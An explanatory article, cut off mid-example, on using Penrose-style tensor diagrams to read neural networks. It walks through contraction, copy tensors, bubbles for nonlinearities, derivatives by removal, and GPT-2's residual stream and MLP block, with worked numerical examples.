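# Tensor diagrams for reading neural networks

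## How a tensor diagram is read

A tensor diagram shows a calculation with arrays of numbers. Each array is a shape, usually a circle or a box, and each of its indices is a line leaving the shape. A table of numbers has two indices, one for the row and one for the column, so its shape has two lines. Where a line connects two shapes, the calculation multiplies matching entries of the two arrays and adds up the products. Physicists have used these diagrams for about fifty years. Since 2024, researchers studying what trained neural networks compute have used them too, because neural networks mostly multiply arrays and add.

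### Origin and names

Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist, set out the notation in 1971 in "Applications of Negative Dimensional Tensors". Biamonte (2019), in *Lectures on Quantum Tensor Networks*, credits the Victorian mathematician Arthur Cayley with earlier graphical languages for algebra, and Penrose with pioneering many of the uses. *Boosting Vector Calculus with the Graphical Notation* (2019) recounts that Penrose used the notation in general relativity, the theory of angular momentum, and twistor theory, his approach to the geometry of space and time.

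The notation spread mainly through quantum physics. Richard Feynman devised a related set of diagrams, and David Deutsch then used diagrams of this sort to define the quantum circuit, now the usual way to write a program for a quantum computer. Biamonte describes a quantum circuit as a tensor diagram with restrictions on which shapes may appear and how they may connect. Physicists also had reason to use diagrams because quantum states are so large. The state of many particles is an array with one index per particle, which is far too large to store, so physicists approximate it with many small arrays joined together, called a tensor network. Numerical analysts arrived at the same constructions independently, according to *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (2026).

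This history has left several names for more or less the same drawing: Penrose notation, tensor-network diagram, string diagram. *Matrices as Tensor Network Diagrams*, a post on the mathematics blog Math3ma, attributes the choice of name to the field. Physicists and machine-learning researchers mostly want to compute something and speak of tensor networks, while category theorists, who study maps in general and how they compose, mostly want to prove something and speak of string diagrams. The strings in a string diagram can stand for much more than the indices of an array, but a neural network needs only the case in which they stand for finite-dimensional vector spaces, which nLab, an online reference work on category theory, identifies with Penrose's notation.

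*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) applies the notation to neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a trained network has learned. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes the people who use tensor diagrams for this as a smaller community within the field.

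### Activations, weights and tensors

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies the incoming list by a large table of numbers, called a weight matrix, to get the outgoing list. Training sets the entries of this matrix, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change. Between these multiplications, a network also applies nonlinear functions, for which the notation needs an extra symbol. The version of the language model GPT-2 that Taylor draws represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by a list of 768 numbers. It distinguishes 50,257 tokens, so the weight matrix that turns a token into its list has 50,257 times 768 entries, or about 38.6 million.

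For reading networks, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A single number has none, a list (a vector) has one, a table (a matrix) has two, and a block of numbers has three. In a diagram, each index is drawn as a line called a wire. Many papers, including Taylor's, call it a leg.

```
vector        matrix                three-index tensor

[v]── i       i ──[M]── j           i ──[T]── j

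│

k
```

The shape itself doesn't show the tensor's entries, but fixing a value on every wire picks one out. Taylor's example is a three-index tensor whose entry at i = 0, j = 2, k = 0 is 0.157 (counting from zero). With those values on its three wires, the drawing stands for 0.157. Fixing fewer wires leaves a smaller tensor. For example, fixing only k leaves a matrix with indices i and j, which is one slice of the original tensor.

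Mathematicians define a tensor more abstractly, as a multilinear map. This is a function of several vectors that is linear in each one while the others stay fixed, so doubling any single input doubles the output. A matrix M gives such a function of two vectors u and v, which is the sum of $u_i M_{ij} v_j$ over all i and j. Taylor notes that the map and the array are equivalent once someone has chosen a basis, meaning a set of coordinate axes for each wire. A network's weights are stored as arrays, with the axes already chosen, so the plain definition is enough for most purposes.

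A wire in a tensor diagram stands for an index. Its only property besides its two ends is its size, the number of values the index can take. Wires have no direction of flow, but they are easy to confuse with the arrows in circuit drawings, which interpretability researchers also use. In circuit drawings, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines them, the nodes are parts of a model, such as a layer or a learned feature, and each arrow stands for information flowing from one part to another.

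### Side by side, joined, free

Take two short vectors, v = (5, 6) and w = (2, 3), and draw them next to each other without connecting them. Placing shapes side by side stands for the product of every entry of the one with every entry of the other:

$$v_i w_j = \begin{pmatrix} 5\cdot 2 & 5\cdot 3 \\ 6\cdot 2 & 6\cdot 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 15 \\ 12 & 18 \end{pmatrix}$$

The drawing has two open wires, one from each vector, so the result is a matrix. This operation is called the outer product or tensor product.

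Connecting the wire of v to the wire of w merges their indices into one, so only the products with i = j remain. These are 10 and 18, and the joined wire represents their sum, 28. This is the dot product, $\sum_i v_i w_i$. Multiplying entries that share an index and summing over that index is called contraction, and the whole notation is based on this operation. The two wires must have the same size so that each entry of one vector pairs with an entry of the other.

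*Tensor Networks*, an introduction for interpretability researchers, describes a joined wire as a sum over basis vectors, the vectors with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Attaching a basis vector to a wire fixes the wire's value. So to evaluate a joined wire, one fixes the value 0 at both ends and multiplies, does the same for every other value, and adds the results.

Wires with one open end are free wires, and they give the shape of the result. Tarasov and colleagues state that contracting a tensor with N indices and a tensor with M indices over K pairs gives a result with N + M − 2K indices. Each joined wire uses up one index from each tensor. Joining two vectors with one wire leaves 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 indices, so the result is a number. Joining two matrices with one wire leaves 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 indices, so the result is a matrix, the usual matrix product.

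A tensor with $N$ free wires of size $d$ holds $d^N$ numbers, so ten wires of size ten give ten billion entries. According to *Tensor Networks*, the tensors implicit in deep neural networks have over a thousand indices. An array that large can't be stored, but a diagram of many small tensors with joined wires describes it completely, and the computer stores only the small tensors.

### One product in four forms

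Let M be a 2 by 2 matrix and multiply it by the vector v = (5, 6) from before. In numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1\cdot 5 + 2\cdot 6 \\ 3\cdot 5 + 4\cdot 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 17 \\ 39 \end{pmatrix}$$

As an index formula, with y for the result, i for the row and j for the column, the same calculation is

$$y_i = \sum_j M_{ij} v_j .$$

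In code it is an einsum, short for Einstein summation, a function that the common array libraries (NumPy, PyTorch and JAX) all provide:

```
y = einsum('ij,j->i', M, v)
```

The letters before the comma name the indices of M, the letter after the comma names the index of v, and the letters after the arrow name the indices of the result. The letter j appears in both inputs, so the function multiplies entries with equal j. Since j does not appear after the arrow, the function then sums over j.

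The diagram is a box M with one wire on its left, for i, and one on its right, for j, with the right-hand wire running into a circle v:

```
i ──[M]── j ──[v]
```

The diagram's open wires determine the shape of the result. Only wire i is open here, so the result is a vector with as many entries as M has rows. Each entry is a sum over the joined wire j. For i = 0, j = 0 contributes 1 · 5 and j = 1 contributes 2 · 6, for a total of 17. For i = 1, the total is 39. Erasing the letters i and j would still leave a correct diagram of a matrix times a vector.

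Erasing them does lose information, though, because a plain circle with two unlabelled wires doesn't show which wire is the row index and which is the column index. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026), whose diagrams translate directly into einsum code, writes the matrix-vector product as `'ij,i->j'`, which sums over the row index and leaves the column index free. With the same M and v, that einsum gives (1 · 5 + 3 · 6, 2 · 5 + 4 · 6) = (23, 34), where the other order gave (17, 39). Both are valid, because whoever writes down the weights chooses whether the network's input goes in along the rows or the columns, and papers differ. A careful diagram therefore either labels the wires or uses an asymmetric shape.

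### Bare wires, dots, flips and thick wires

A wire with no shape on it stands for the identity matrix, which has 1 where row and column agree and 0 elsewhere, and so leaves any vector unchanged. This fits the rest of the notation, because inserting an identity matrix into a wire only makes the wire longer. Bent wires have the same role in Biamonte's lectures, and a wire that curves away and then back may be pulled straight, a rule he traces to page 231 of Penrose's paper. He also quotes Penrose's remark that the distinction between upper and lower indices, which is important in much of physics, stops mattering once the wires can bend. The distinction hardly arises for arrays of real numbers in a computer.

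A plain wire has two ends, so it can link only two shapes, but some calculations use one index in three places. For example, the entrywise product of v and w multiplies 5 by 2 and 6 by 3 and keeps the results separate, giving (10, 18). Its einsum is `'i,i->i'`, where i appears twice before the arrow and once after it. The diagram for this needs the copy tensor, which is drawn as a dot with wires leaving it. Its entries are 1 where all its indices are equal and 0 everywhere else. With three wires of size 2, it has eight entries, and only those at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are 1. When v is attached to one wire and w to another, the third wire carries their entrywise product. Papers also call the dot a delta tensor or a spider.

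Placing v and w side by side gives all four products, connecting them through a dot gives the diagonal, 10 and 18, and joining their wires gives the sum of the diagonal, 28. By the same definition, a dot with two wires is the identity matrix, which is the same as a bare wire, and a dot with one wire is a list of ones. Capping a free wire with a one-wired dot therefore sums over that index, as the einsum `'ik->i'` does when it adds up the entries of each row of a matrix. Attaching a vector to a three-wired dot gives a diagonal matrix with the vector's entries down the diagonal. Building the dot as an actual array in a program is inefficient because, as Taylor remarks, it is far quicker to rearrange the data directly.

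A somewhat larger example from Taylor uses a matrix-like combination of three tensors,

$$M_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} A_{iab}\, v_b\, B_{abj} ,$$

where the index b occurs three times. In the drawing, two wires run from A to B, one for a and one for b. On the b wire sits a dot, and v hangs from it. The wires i and j are free at either side, so the result is a matrix. Someone reading the formula has to notice the third b; in the drawing it is a dot on a line.

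The transpose of a matrix swaps its rows and columns, so the entry at row i and column j moves to row j and column i. In einsum letters this is `'ij->ji'`. In a diagram, the numbers and connections stay the same, and only the order in which one reads the two free wires changes. Diagrams usually show this by reflecting the shape, so that the left wire is now on the right. *Tensor Networks* draws a box with a nook at one end, which makes the reflection visible. Math3ma suggests keeping circles and squares for symmetric matrices, which equal their own transposes, because these shapes look the same when reflected.

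Several wires can also merge into one. A matrix with indices i and j, of sizes 5 and 3, holds fifteen numbers, which a computer can also store as a single list. In the diagram, the two wires become one thicker wire of size 15, with one value for each pair (i, j). Splitting the thick wire reverses the step. Taylor gives the example of a four-index tensor that becomes a matrix when i is grouped with l and k with j, which in code takes a rearrangement and a reshape. Two bare wires side by side, of sizes 5 and 3, group into one bare wire of size 15. In algebra, this means that the Kronecker product of a 5 by 5 identity matrix with a 3 by 3 identity matrix (the block matrix made by replacing each entry of the first with a copy of the second scaled by that entry) is the 15 by 15 identity matrix. Grouping loses no numbers, but a reader who sees only the thick wire cannot tell that it was once a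 5 and a 3.

### Sliding a shape round a loop

The trace of a square matrix $A$, written $\mathrm{Tr}(A)$, is the sum of its diagonal entries, $\sum_i A_{ii}$. Both indices are the same, so the diagram joins the two wires of $A$ into a loop that leaves $A$ on the right and returns on the left. No wires are free, so the diagram represents a single number.

Put two matrices on the loop. Starting just before A and going round, the reader meets A and then B, so the drawing is Tr(AB). Starting just before B, the reader meets B and then A, and the same drawing is Tr(BA). Sliding one shape round the loop past the starting point turns the one reading into the other, and since no connection changes, the two numbers must be equal. Written out, the equality is

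$$\mathrm{Tr}(AB) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ji} = \sum_{i,j} B_{ji} A_{ij} = \mathrm{Tr}(BA),$$

which is not hard either, but a reader has to check the letters to see that nothing went astray. With numbers the result looks less obvious. Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (5, 2). Then

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 5 \\ 20 & 11 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 11 & 18 \end{pmatrix}.$$

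AB and BA differ in every entry, but their traces, 10 + 11 and 3 + 18, are both 21. The traces also agree when A and B aren't square. If A is 2 by 3 and B is 3 by 2, then AB is 2 by 2 and BA is 3 by 3, but both traces are the same loop read from different starting points, with one wire of size 2 and one of size 3.

With three shapes on the loop, Tr(ABC) equals Tr(BCA) and Tr(CAB), because each is the same loop read from a different starting point. Tr(ABC) does not in general equal Tr(ACB), because sliding the shapes along the wire cannot move B and C past each other.

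In diagrams without loops, too, the shapes can go anywhere on the page without changing the answer, as long as the connections stay the same. Taylor made this point in the comments on *graphical tensor notation for interpretability*, the forum version of the paper, after agreeing with a reader that one matrix-vector drawing reversed the conventional order.

### Ten tensors at once

None of this is worth much for a matrix and a vector, where the formula is as short as the picture. Taylor's case for the notation rests on larger calculations, and the example that makes it best is a contraction of ten tensors over thirteen indices:

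$$\sum_{ijklmnopqrstu} V_{ir} A_{ij} W_{rks} B_{jkl} X_{smt} C_{lmn} Y_{tou} D_{nop} E_{pq} Z_{uq}$$

What kind of object is this? To answer from the formula, a reader has to go through the thirteen letters one at a time, find each of them in the ten sets of subscripts, and check that none is left over. The drawing is a ladder:

```
[A]─ j ─[B]─ l ─[C]─ n ─[D]─ p ─[E]
 │       │       │       │       │
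 i       k       m       o       q
 │       │       │       │       │
[V]─ r ─[W]─ s ─[X]─ t ─[Y]─ u ─[Z]
```

No wire has an open end, so the result is a single number. The four corner shapes have two wires each and the other six have three, which makes 26 wire ends, and the thirteen joins connect all of them in pairs.

Taylor calls the einsum version about as bad as the formula. That is a little unfair on one point, because the code ends in `'p q, u q ->'`, and having nothing after the arrow means the result is a single number. But the programmer typed that empty side. If a letter had mistakenly appeared in only one tensor, einsum would have summed over it too and still returned a single number. The drawing would show this mistake as a wire with nothing at its far end. Neither the formula nor the code makes it visible that the ten tensors form two rows of five, with each tensor linked to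 the one across from it.

That layout affects how much computation is needed. With ten values on every wire, summing term by term would mean adding up ten trillion products. Contracting the top row first and then working along the bottom takes much less computation, but it creates a tensor with five free wires, the five rungs of the ladder, and so 100,000 entries. Taylor's better order zigzags between the rows from left to right: A with V, then B, then W, then C, and so on. No intermediate tensor then has more than three wires, or 1,000 entries, and the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the ladder. Every order gives the same number, but finding the one that needs the least computation for an arbitrary diagram is NP-hard. No known method stays fast as diagrams grow, though Taylor reports that simple rules of thumb usually get fairly close.

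The ladder also gives derivatives. If the ten tensors are independent, meaning that none is a copy or a function of another, the final number is linear in B, and its derivative with respect to B is the ladder with B removed. Removing B leaves the three wires j, k and l open, so the derivative is a three-index tensor of the same shape as B. Each of its entries gives the rate at which the final number changes with the corresponding entry of B.

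## A dense network and the functions between its layers

A dense network is the simplest neural network to draw. In each of its layers, every entry of the input can affect every entry of the output. Without the nonlinear functions between the weight matrices, the diagram is a plain chain:

```
i ──[W3]── j ──[W2]── k ──[W1]── l ──[x]
```

The input x is at the right end of the chain, and the open wire i indexes the output vector. The chain has the same order as the formula $y = W_3 W_2 W_1 x$, so the layer that acts first, $W_1$, is the rightmost layer.

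### A chain that collapses

Take a network with two layers and these numbers:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

W2 has a single row, so it needs only one wire, and the network's output is a single number. Starting from the right, W1 times x is (−1, 4), and W2 turns that into 3 · (−1) + 1 · 4 = 1. Starting from the left, W2 times W1 is the row (5, −2), and that row times x is 5 − 4 = 1. Both orders add the same four products, 3, −6, 2 and 2, one for each pair of values on the two joined wires, but group them differently.

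The left-hand route used x only in the last step. As Taylor points out, a network made only of matrices is therefore equivalent to a single weight matrix, however many layers it has, and that matrix can be computed without an input.

Most layers also add a fixed vector, called the bias, after the multiplication. This is awkward to draw, because shapes on the same page multiply, and the notation has no way to add inside a diagram. In a footnote, Taylor absorbs the bias into the matrix by appending a 1 to the input and widening the matrix to match. For a bias of (5, −1), the first layer becomes

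$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 5 \\ 2 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is (−1, 4) plus (5, −1). The wire between x and W1 now has size 3 instead of 2, and the drawing is otherwise the same. If the second layer has a bias too, the first matrix needs an extra row (0, 0, 1) to pass the 1 along.

The chain still collapses into one matrix. W2 times the widened matrix is (5, −2, 14), where 14 is W2 times the bias. But the layer is now linear in the lengthened vector, not in x. Doubling x changes the lengthened vector to (2, 4, 1), whose last entry is still 1, so the output goes from 15 to 16 instead of doubling. The remaining examples set the bias to zero.

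### Bubbles

For neural networks, Taylor adds a symbol for nonlinear functions, which quantum physicists never needed because their calculations use only contractions. The symbol is the bubble, a closed outline around part of a diagram. The reader contracts everything inside the bubble into one tensor, then applies the function to that tensor. The result is an ordinary tensor, whose wires cross the outline and join the rest of the diagram.

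A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others alone. In the small network it goes between the two matrices:

```
        ┌─ ReLU ─────────────┐
[W2]─ j ┼───[W1]── k ──[x]   │
        └────────────────────┘
```

Inside the bubble, W1 times x gives the network's hidden values, (−1, 4), as before. ReLU turns them into (0, 4), and W2 then gives 3 · 0 + 1 · 4 = 4. Without ReLU, the chain gave 1.

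The bubble rules out starting from the left, because wire j joins W2 to the output of ReLU, which does not exist until the sum over k is complete. Applying ReLU to the separate products before adding them gives a different result. The first hidden value is 1 + (−2) = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, but applying ReLU to 1 and −2 separately gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Contraction works in any order because multiplication distributes over addition, but ReLU does not distribute over addition.

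No single matrix can replace the whole network. Negating the input of a matrix negates its output, so a matrix that matches the network's output of 4 at (1, 2) must give −4 at (−1, −2). The network's hidden values at (−1, −2) are (1, −4), which become (1, 0), and its output is 3.

A bubble restricts the order only across its outline. If two matrices follow each other inside one bubble with no function between them, they still merge into one. In a deeper network the bubbles nest, one inside the next, like the brackets in

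$$y = W_3\,\sigma_2\big(W_2\,\sigma_1(W_1 x)\big),$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the functions. The computation has to begin in the innermost bubble and work outwards. A reader can therefore see from the outlines which matrices could merge and which have to wait for an input. What the outline doesn't show is how the function treats the tensor inside. ReLU acts on each entry alone, while softmax, the function that turns an attention head's scores into proportions, needs a whole row of entries at once. The reader has to know this from the label.

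### Other signs for a function

Verret (2019) made an earlier attempt than Taylor's bubbles in *tensor network diagrams of typical neural network*, because textbook pictures leave out the operations. One such picture shows a recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and feeds its previous hidden vector back in at each step. An arrow from the current input meets an arrow from the previous hidden vector, but the picture doesn't show whether the network adds the two, multiplies them or places them end to end. According to the equations, the network adds them, together with a single bias, and then applies tanh, a smooth function that maps any number to between −1 and 1.

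Verret's own diagrams add two symbols to the shapes and wires of tensor networks. A teardrop stands for an operation on matching entries, with its corner marking the output, and an arrowhead stands for a nonlinear function. The arrowhead shows where the function acts but, unlike a bubble, does not enclose the part of the calculation that must come first.

Verret presents these drawings as an exercise in understanding networks, not as accepted tensor-network diagrams, because they use parallel wires differently from physics. In physics, two parallel wires stand for all products of their entries, so two wires of size 768 together carry 589,824 numbers. That would soon become impractical in a neural network, so parallel wires in Verret's drawings mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, which takes 1,536 numbers. Taylor's appended 1 avoids this conflict for biases because it turns an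 addition into part of a matrix product.

Barbiero makes reading order part of the notation. The input node is grey, and the reader works from left to right or from top to bottom, because a nonlinear function makes the diagram asymmetric. The code for one layer shows where the contraction ends:

```
z1 = sigma(einsum('bj,ij->bi', X, W0))
```

Here `sigma` is the nonlinear function, and the index b runs over a batch of inputs that the network processes together. The einsum covers everything that shapes and wires can express, and `sigma` is an ordinary function call outside it. In such a diagram, the function looks like another node on a wire, so it is easy to mistake for a matrix that could slide along the wire or merge with another matrix.

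The Tensor Cookbook's *What are Tensor Diagrams?* describes Thomas Ahle's tensorgrad as a Python library for symbolic tensor manipulation and derivatives. The expressions it computes with can include functions. Its user guide, TensorGrad, lists ReLU, the exponential and softmax among the built-in operations, and the library can export an expression as a diagram. In a comment on *graphical tensor notation for interpretability*, Ahle called the project a generalization of the notation to general functions. Taylor liked the way it draws functions, comparing it to peering inside them, and expected arranging the tensors neatly on the page to be the harder part.

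A bubble, an arrowhead or a fixed reading direction shows the reader where rearranging has to stop, but gives no new rule for rearranging past that point. Tensorgrad does have such a rule, but only for derivatives. *Named Tensor Notation* (Chiang, Rush and Barak, 2021), which proposes identifying the axes of arrays by name instead of position, judges graphical notations best suited to linear functions. It adds that pictures take the author more effort and have a less transparent relation to code. Barbiero's line-by-line einsums answer the complaint about code well. Barbiero largely agrees about linear functions, and calls the treatment of nonlinearities an ad hoc extension of a notation that is exact for multilinear operations.

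### Two operations called copying

Taylor remarks that quantum physics does not allow even copying. This sounds odd in a notation that has a copy tensor because "copying" refers to two different operations.

Attaching x = (1, 2) to a three-wired copy tensor gives the diagonal matrix on the left below. Duplicating x means drawing it twice, which gives the matrix on the right, containing all pairwise products of the entries of x.

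$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

If x doubles to (2, 4), the diagonal matrix also doubles, to 2 and 4 on the diagonal, because the copy tensor is linear. Duplication is not linear, since every entry of the other matrix is a product of two entries of x and therefore quadruples.

The two operations agree on basis vectors, which is how the copy tensor gets its name. For the basis vector (0, 1), both give the matrix with a single 1 in the lower right corner. They differ on (1, 2), which is (1, 0) plus twice (0, 1). The copy tensor copies each basis vector separately and adds the results in the same proportions, so it never multiplies different entries together.

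Duplicating a tensor breaks linearity only when the network later multiplies the copies together, as Taylor explains in a footnote. A network that adds one copy of x to W times the other computes x + Wx, which doubles when x doubles. Bilinear layers multiply two linear functions of the same x, so they are nonlinear without needing a bubble. In a diagram, duplicating a tensor is easy to confuse with using a copy tensor. Barbiero draws duplication by branching all of the tensor's wires, and a forked wire looks much like a copy tensor's dot.

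One formula can contain both. The *Tensorgrad* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces an example in which the library finds the second derivative of cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities p fit the right answer. Apart from a constant factor, the result is

$$\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\mathsf T} .$$

The first term is p attached to a copy tensor, and the second is p drawn twice. For p = (0.25, 0.75), the first is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.25 and 0.75, and the second is a full matrix with entries 0.0625, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.5625. Someone who read both terms as the same kind of copying would get zero when subtracting them.

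### Derivatives by removal

The removal rule from the ten-tensor ladder also works on the small chain, and there it is easy to check. Without ReLU, the output is

$$y = \sum_{j,k} (W_2)_j\,(W_1)_{jk}\,x_k .$$

Each entry of W1 appears in exactly one term, multiplied by an entry of W2 and an entry of x. If that entry of W1 rises by a small amount, y rises by the same amount times this multiplier, so the multiplier is the derivative. In the drawing, taking out W1 leaves W2 and x unconnected:

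```
[W2]── j        k ──[x]
```

The derivative is the matrix of all their products, with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). If the upper right entry of W1 changes from −1 to 0, the hidden values become (1, 4) and y rises from 1 to 7, which matches the entry 6. The change doesn't have to be small, because y is linear in W1.

Removing a tensor from a diagram gives the derivative with respect to that tensor only if it occurs once. If it occurs more than once, the derivative is the sum of the diagrams left by removing each occurrence in turn. For example, the squared length of x is a diagram with two copies of x joined by a wire. Removing either copy leaves x, so the derivative is 2x. A recurrent network that uses the same matrix at ten steps gives ten diagrams to add.

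The squared-error loss is another case of this. For inputs X, weights W and targets Y, it sums the squares of the entries of XW − Y, so W occurs twice. The code tensorgrad generates for the derivative contracts X with XW − Y, then multiplies by 2. For a single input (1, 2), weights (3, 1) and target 4, the prediction is 5, the error is 1, and the derivative is 2 · 1 · (1, 2) = (2, 4). Removing only one of the two W's would give half of that.

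A function in between calls for the chain rule. Suppose f depends on a matrix Y, which depends on a matrix X. *Matrix differentiation with diagrammatic notation* (2022) writes the derivative as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{ij}} = \sum_{i',j'} \frac{\partial f}{\partial Y_{i'j'}}\,\frac{\partial Y_{i'j'}}{\partial X_{ij}}$$

and draws it as a diagram. The sum runs over the two indices of Y, so it is a contraction over two joined wires, and the two derivatives are ordinary tensors. Ahle's library starts from Penrose's own notation for derivatives and extends it to a full chain rule of this kind.

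When a function acts entry by entry, each output entry depends only on the matching input entry, so the matrix of derivatives is diagonal. In a diagram, this matrix is drawn as a vector attached to a copy tensor. The vector holds the function's slope at each hidden value. For ReLU, the slopes are 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones, and researchers often call them gates. For example, the hidden values (−1, 4) give the gates (0, 1).

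The derivative of the ReLU network with respect to W1 is therefore the outer product of W2, multiplied entrywise by the gates, and x. This gives the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 2). Changing the upper right entry of W1 from −1 to −0.5 leaves the output at 4, consistent with the zero in that position of the derivative. Changing it to 0 raises the output to 7, because the first hidden value becomes positive and its gate opens. The derivative computed with that gate closed then no longer describes the network.

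### A ReLU network near one input

Multiplying a hidden value by its gate gives the same number as applying ReLU to it. The gates (0, 1) times (−1, 4) are (0, 4). So for the input (1, 2), a copy tensor with the gates attached can replace the bubble:

```
[W2]── j ──●── j ──[W1]── k ──[x]
           │
          [g]
```

With g fixed at (0, 1), no outline remains, and the diagram contracts in any order again. W2 times the gates is (0, 1), and (0, 1) times W1 is the row (2, 1). The whole network is now this one row, and (2, 1) times (1, 2) is 4, the same as before. The row is also the derivative of the output with respect to x, so near this input, raising the first entry of x slightly raises the output by twice as much. The weight 3 in W2 has no effect on the row because it multiplies a hidden value that ReLU has set to 0.

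The diagram holds exactly as long as the gates stay the same. With $x = (x_1, x_2)$, the first hidden value is $x_1 - x_2$ and the second is $2x_1 + x_2$. The row (2, 1) is correct wherever the first is zero or negative and the second is zero or positive. These inputs form a wedge of the plane with its corner at the origin. Other inputs have other gates, and the network is a different row there:

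| Inputs | Gates | Network as one row |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ | (1, 1) | (5, −2) |
| $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | (1, 0) | (3, −3) |
| $x_1 \le x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

On the boundary between two wedges, both rows give the same output. At (2, 2), for example, (2, 1) and (5, −2) both give 6. Past the boundary, at (3, 2), the network's output is 11, while the old row (2, 1) gives 8. The nearest boundary to (1, 2) is about 0.7 away, so any smaller change to the input stays within the wedge. Only the second row of the table, with both gates open, equals the product of W2 and W1 from the chain without functions. Biases would shift the boundaries away from the origin and add a constant to each row, and each additional hidden value would add a boundary.

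The gates g depend on x, so the network is not linear in x overall, even though the diagram with gates looks linear. x enters the diagram both through its own wire and through g, and holding g fixed ignores the second dependence. For ReLU, this introduces no error inside a wedge, because the gates are constant there.

With a smooth function, the gates change with every input. The dense layers in Taylor's drawing of GPT-2 use GELU, which multiplies each hidden value by the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below it. At a hidden value of −1, that probability is about 0.16, so a gate of 0.16 reproduces the function's output. The derivative instead needs a gate equal to GELU's slope, which is about −0.08 at −1. A researcher who draws the network with gates therefore has to choose between gates that give the right output and gates that give the right derivative.

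## An attention head of GPT-2

The dense networks above take one vector and return one vector. A transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and most language models since, takes a whole text. It keeps one vector for each token, moves information between these vectors, and returns a list of scores at every position, with one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. To write text, a program samples a token from the probabilities at the last position, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

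### The wires of GPT-2

Taylor starts from the text "The quick brown fox", which GPT-2 receives as the token numbers 464, 2968, 7586 and 21831. As a tensor, this input is a matrix with four rows and 50,257 columns, and each row has a single 1 in the column of its token. Contracting it with the embedding matrix $W_E$ over the vocabulary wire gives a matrix with four rows and 768 columns. A program gets the same rows faster by looking them up in $W_E$. GPT-2 then adds to each row a vector that depends only on the token's position, so the same word in two places starts out as two different vectors.

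Five kinds of wire are enough for the rest of the model:

| Wire | Size in GPT-2 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Position | up to 1,024 | tokens in the text |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | possible tokens |
| Residual | 768 | entries in each token's vector |
| Head | 12 | attention heads in a layer |
| Head size | 64 | entries in the short vectors inside a head |

The position and residual wires run from top to bottom of Taylor's diagram and form its backbone. In outline:

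```
   input text
       │
     [WE]  + position vectors
       │
       ├─────[attention]
       │          │
       +──────────┘
       │
       ├─────[MLP]
       │       │
       +───────┘
       │
       ┊   11 more layers
       │
     [WU]
       │
 scores for the next token
```

The vertical line stands for both wires at once. Each block computes something from a copy of what is on the line and adds the result back. The plus signs are ordinary additions, which the pure notation lacks. Researchers call the vectors on this line the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and is at every point the embedding plus everything the earlier blocks have added. After the twelfth layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns each token's 768 numbers into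 50,257 scores.

### Why the MLP block cannot move information

Every layer has an attention block and an MLP block. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a dense network. In the MLP block, a matrix widens each vector from 768 to 3,072 entries, GELU acts on each entry, and a second matrix narrows the result back to 768.

```
       ┌─ GELU ───────────────┐
p ─────┼────────────────┐     │
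       │               [x]    │
[W↓]─ n ┼───[W↑]── r ────┘     │
       └──────────────────────┘
```

The position wire p runs from x straight out of the bubble without connecting to a weight matrix. The first multiplication, written as an einsum, is `'nr,pr->pn'`. Since p appears once on each side of the arrow, the einsum doesn't sum over positions, and row p of the result depends only on row p of the input. This is still true after GELU, which acts on each entry separately.

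A general linear map from the residual stream to itself would have four wires, a position wire and a residual wire on each side. For a text of four tokens, it would have 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries, most of which would connect different tokens. The MLP block has no connections between tokens, and it applies the same two matrices at every position.

The MLP blocks hold a little under half of GPT-2's parameters, so Taylor's claim that they hold the vast majority of a transformer's parameters is an overstatement for this model. In each layer, the two MLP matrices have about 4.7 million entries and the attention matrices about 2.4 million. Over twelve layers that makes 57 million and 28 million, and the embedding matrix has another 39 million.

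### One head, step by step

The attention block moves information between tokens. Its twelve heads work in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. A head makes three copies of x. It uses two of them to compute how much each token should take from each earlier token, and the third supplies the information each token takes.

For a worked example, take three tokens with residual vectors of size 2 instead of 768:

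$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

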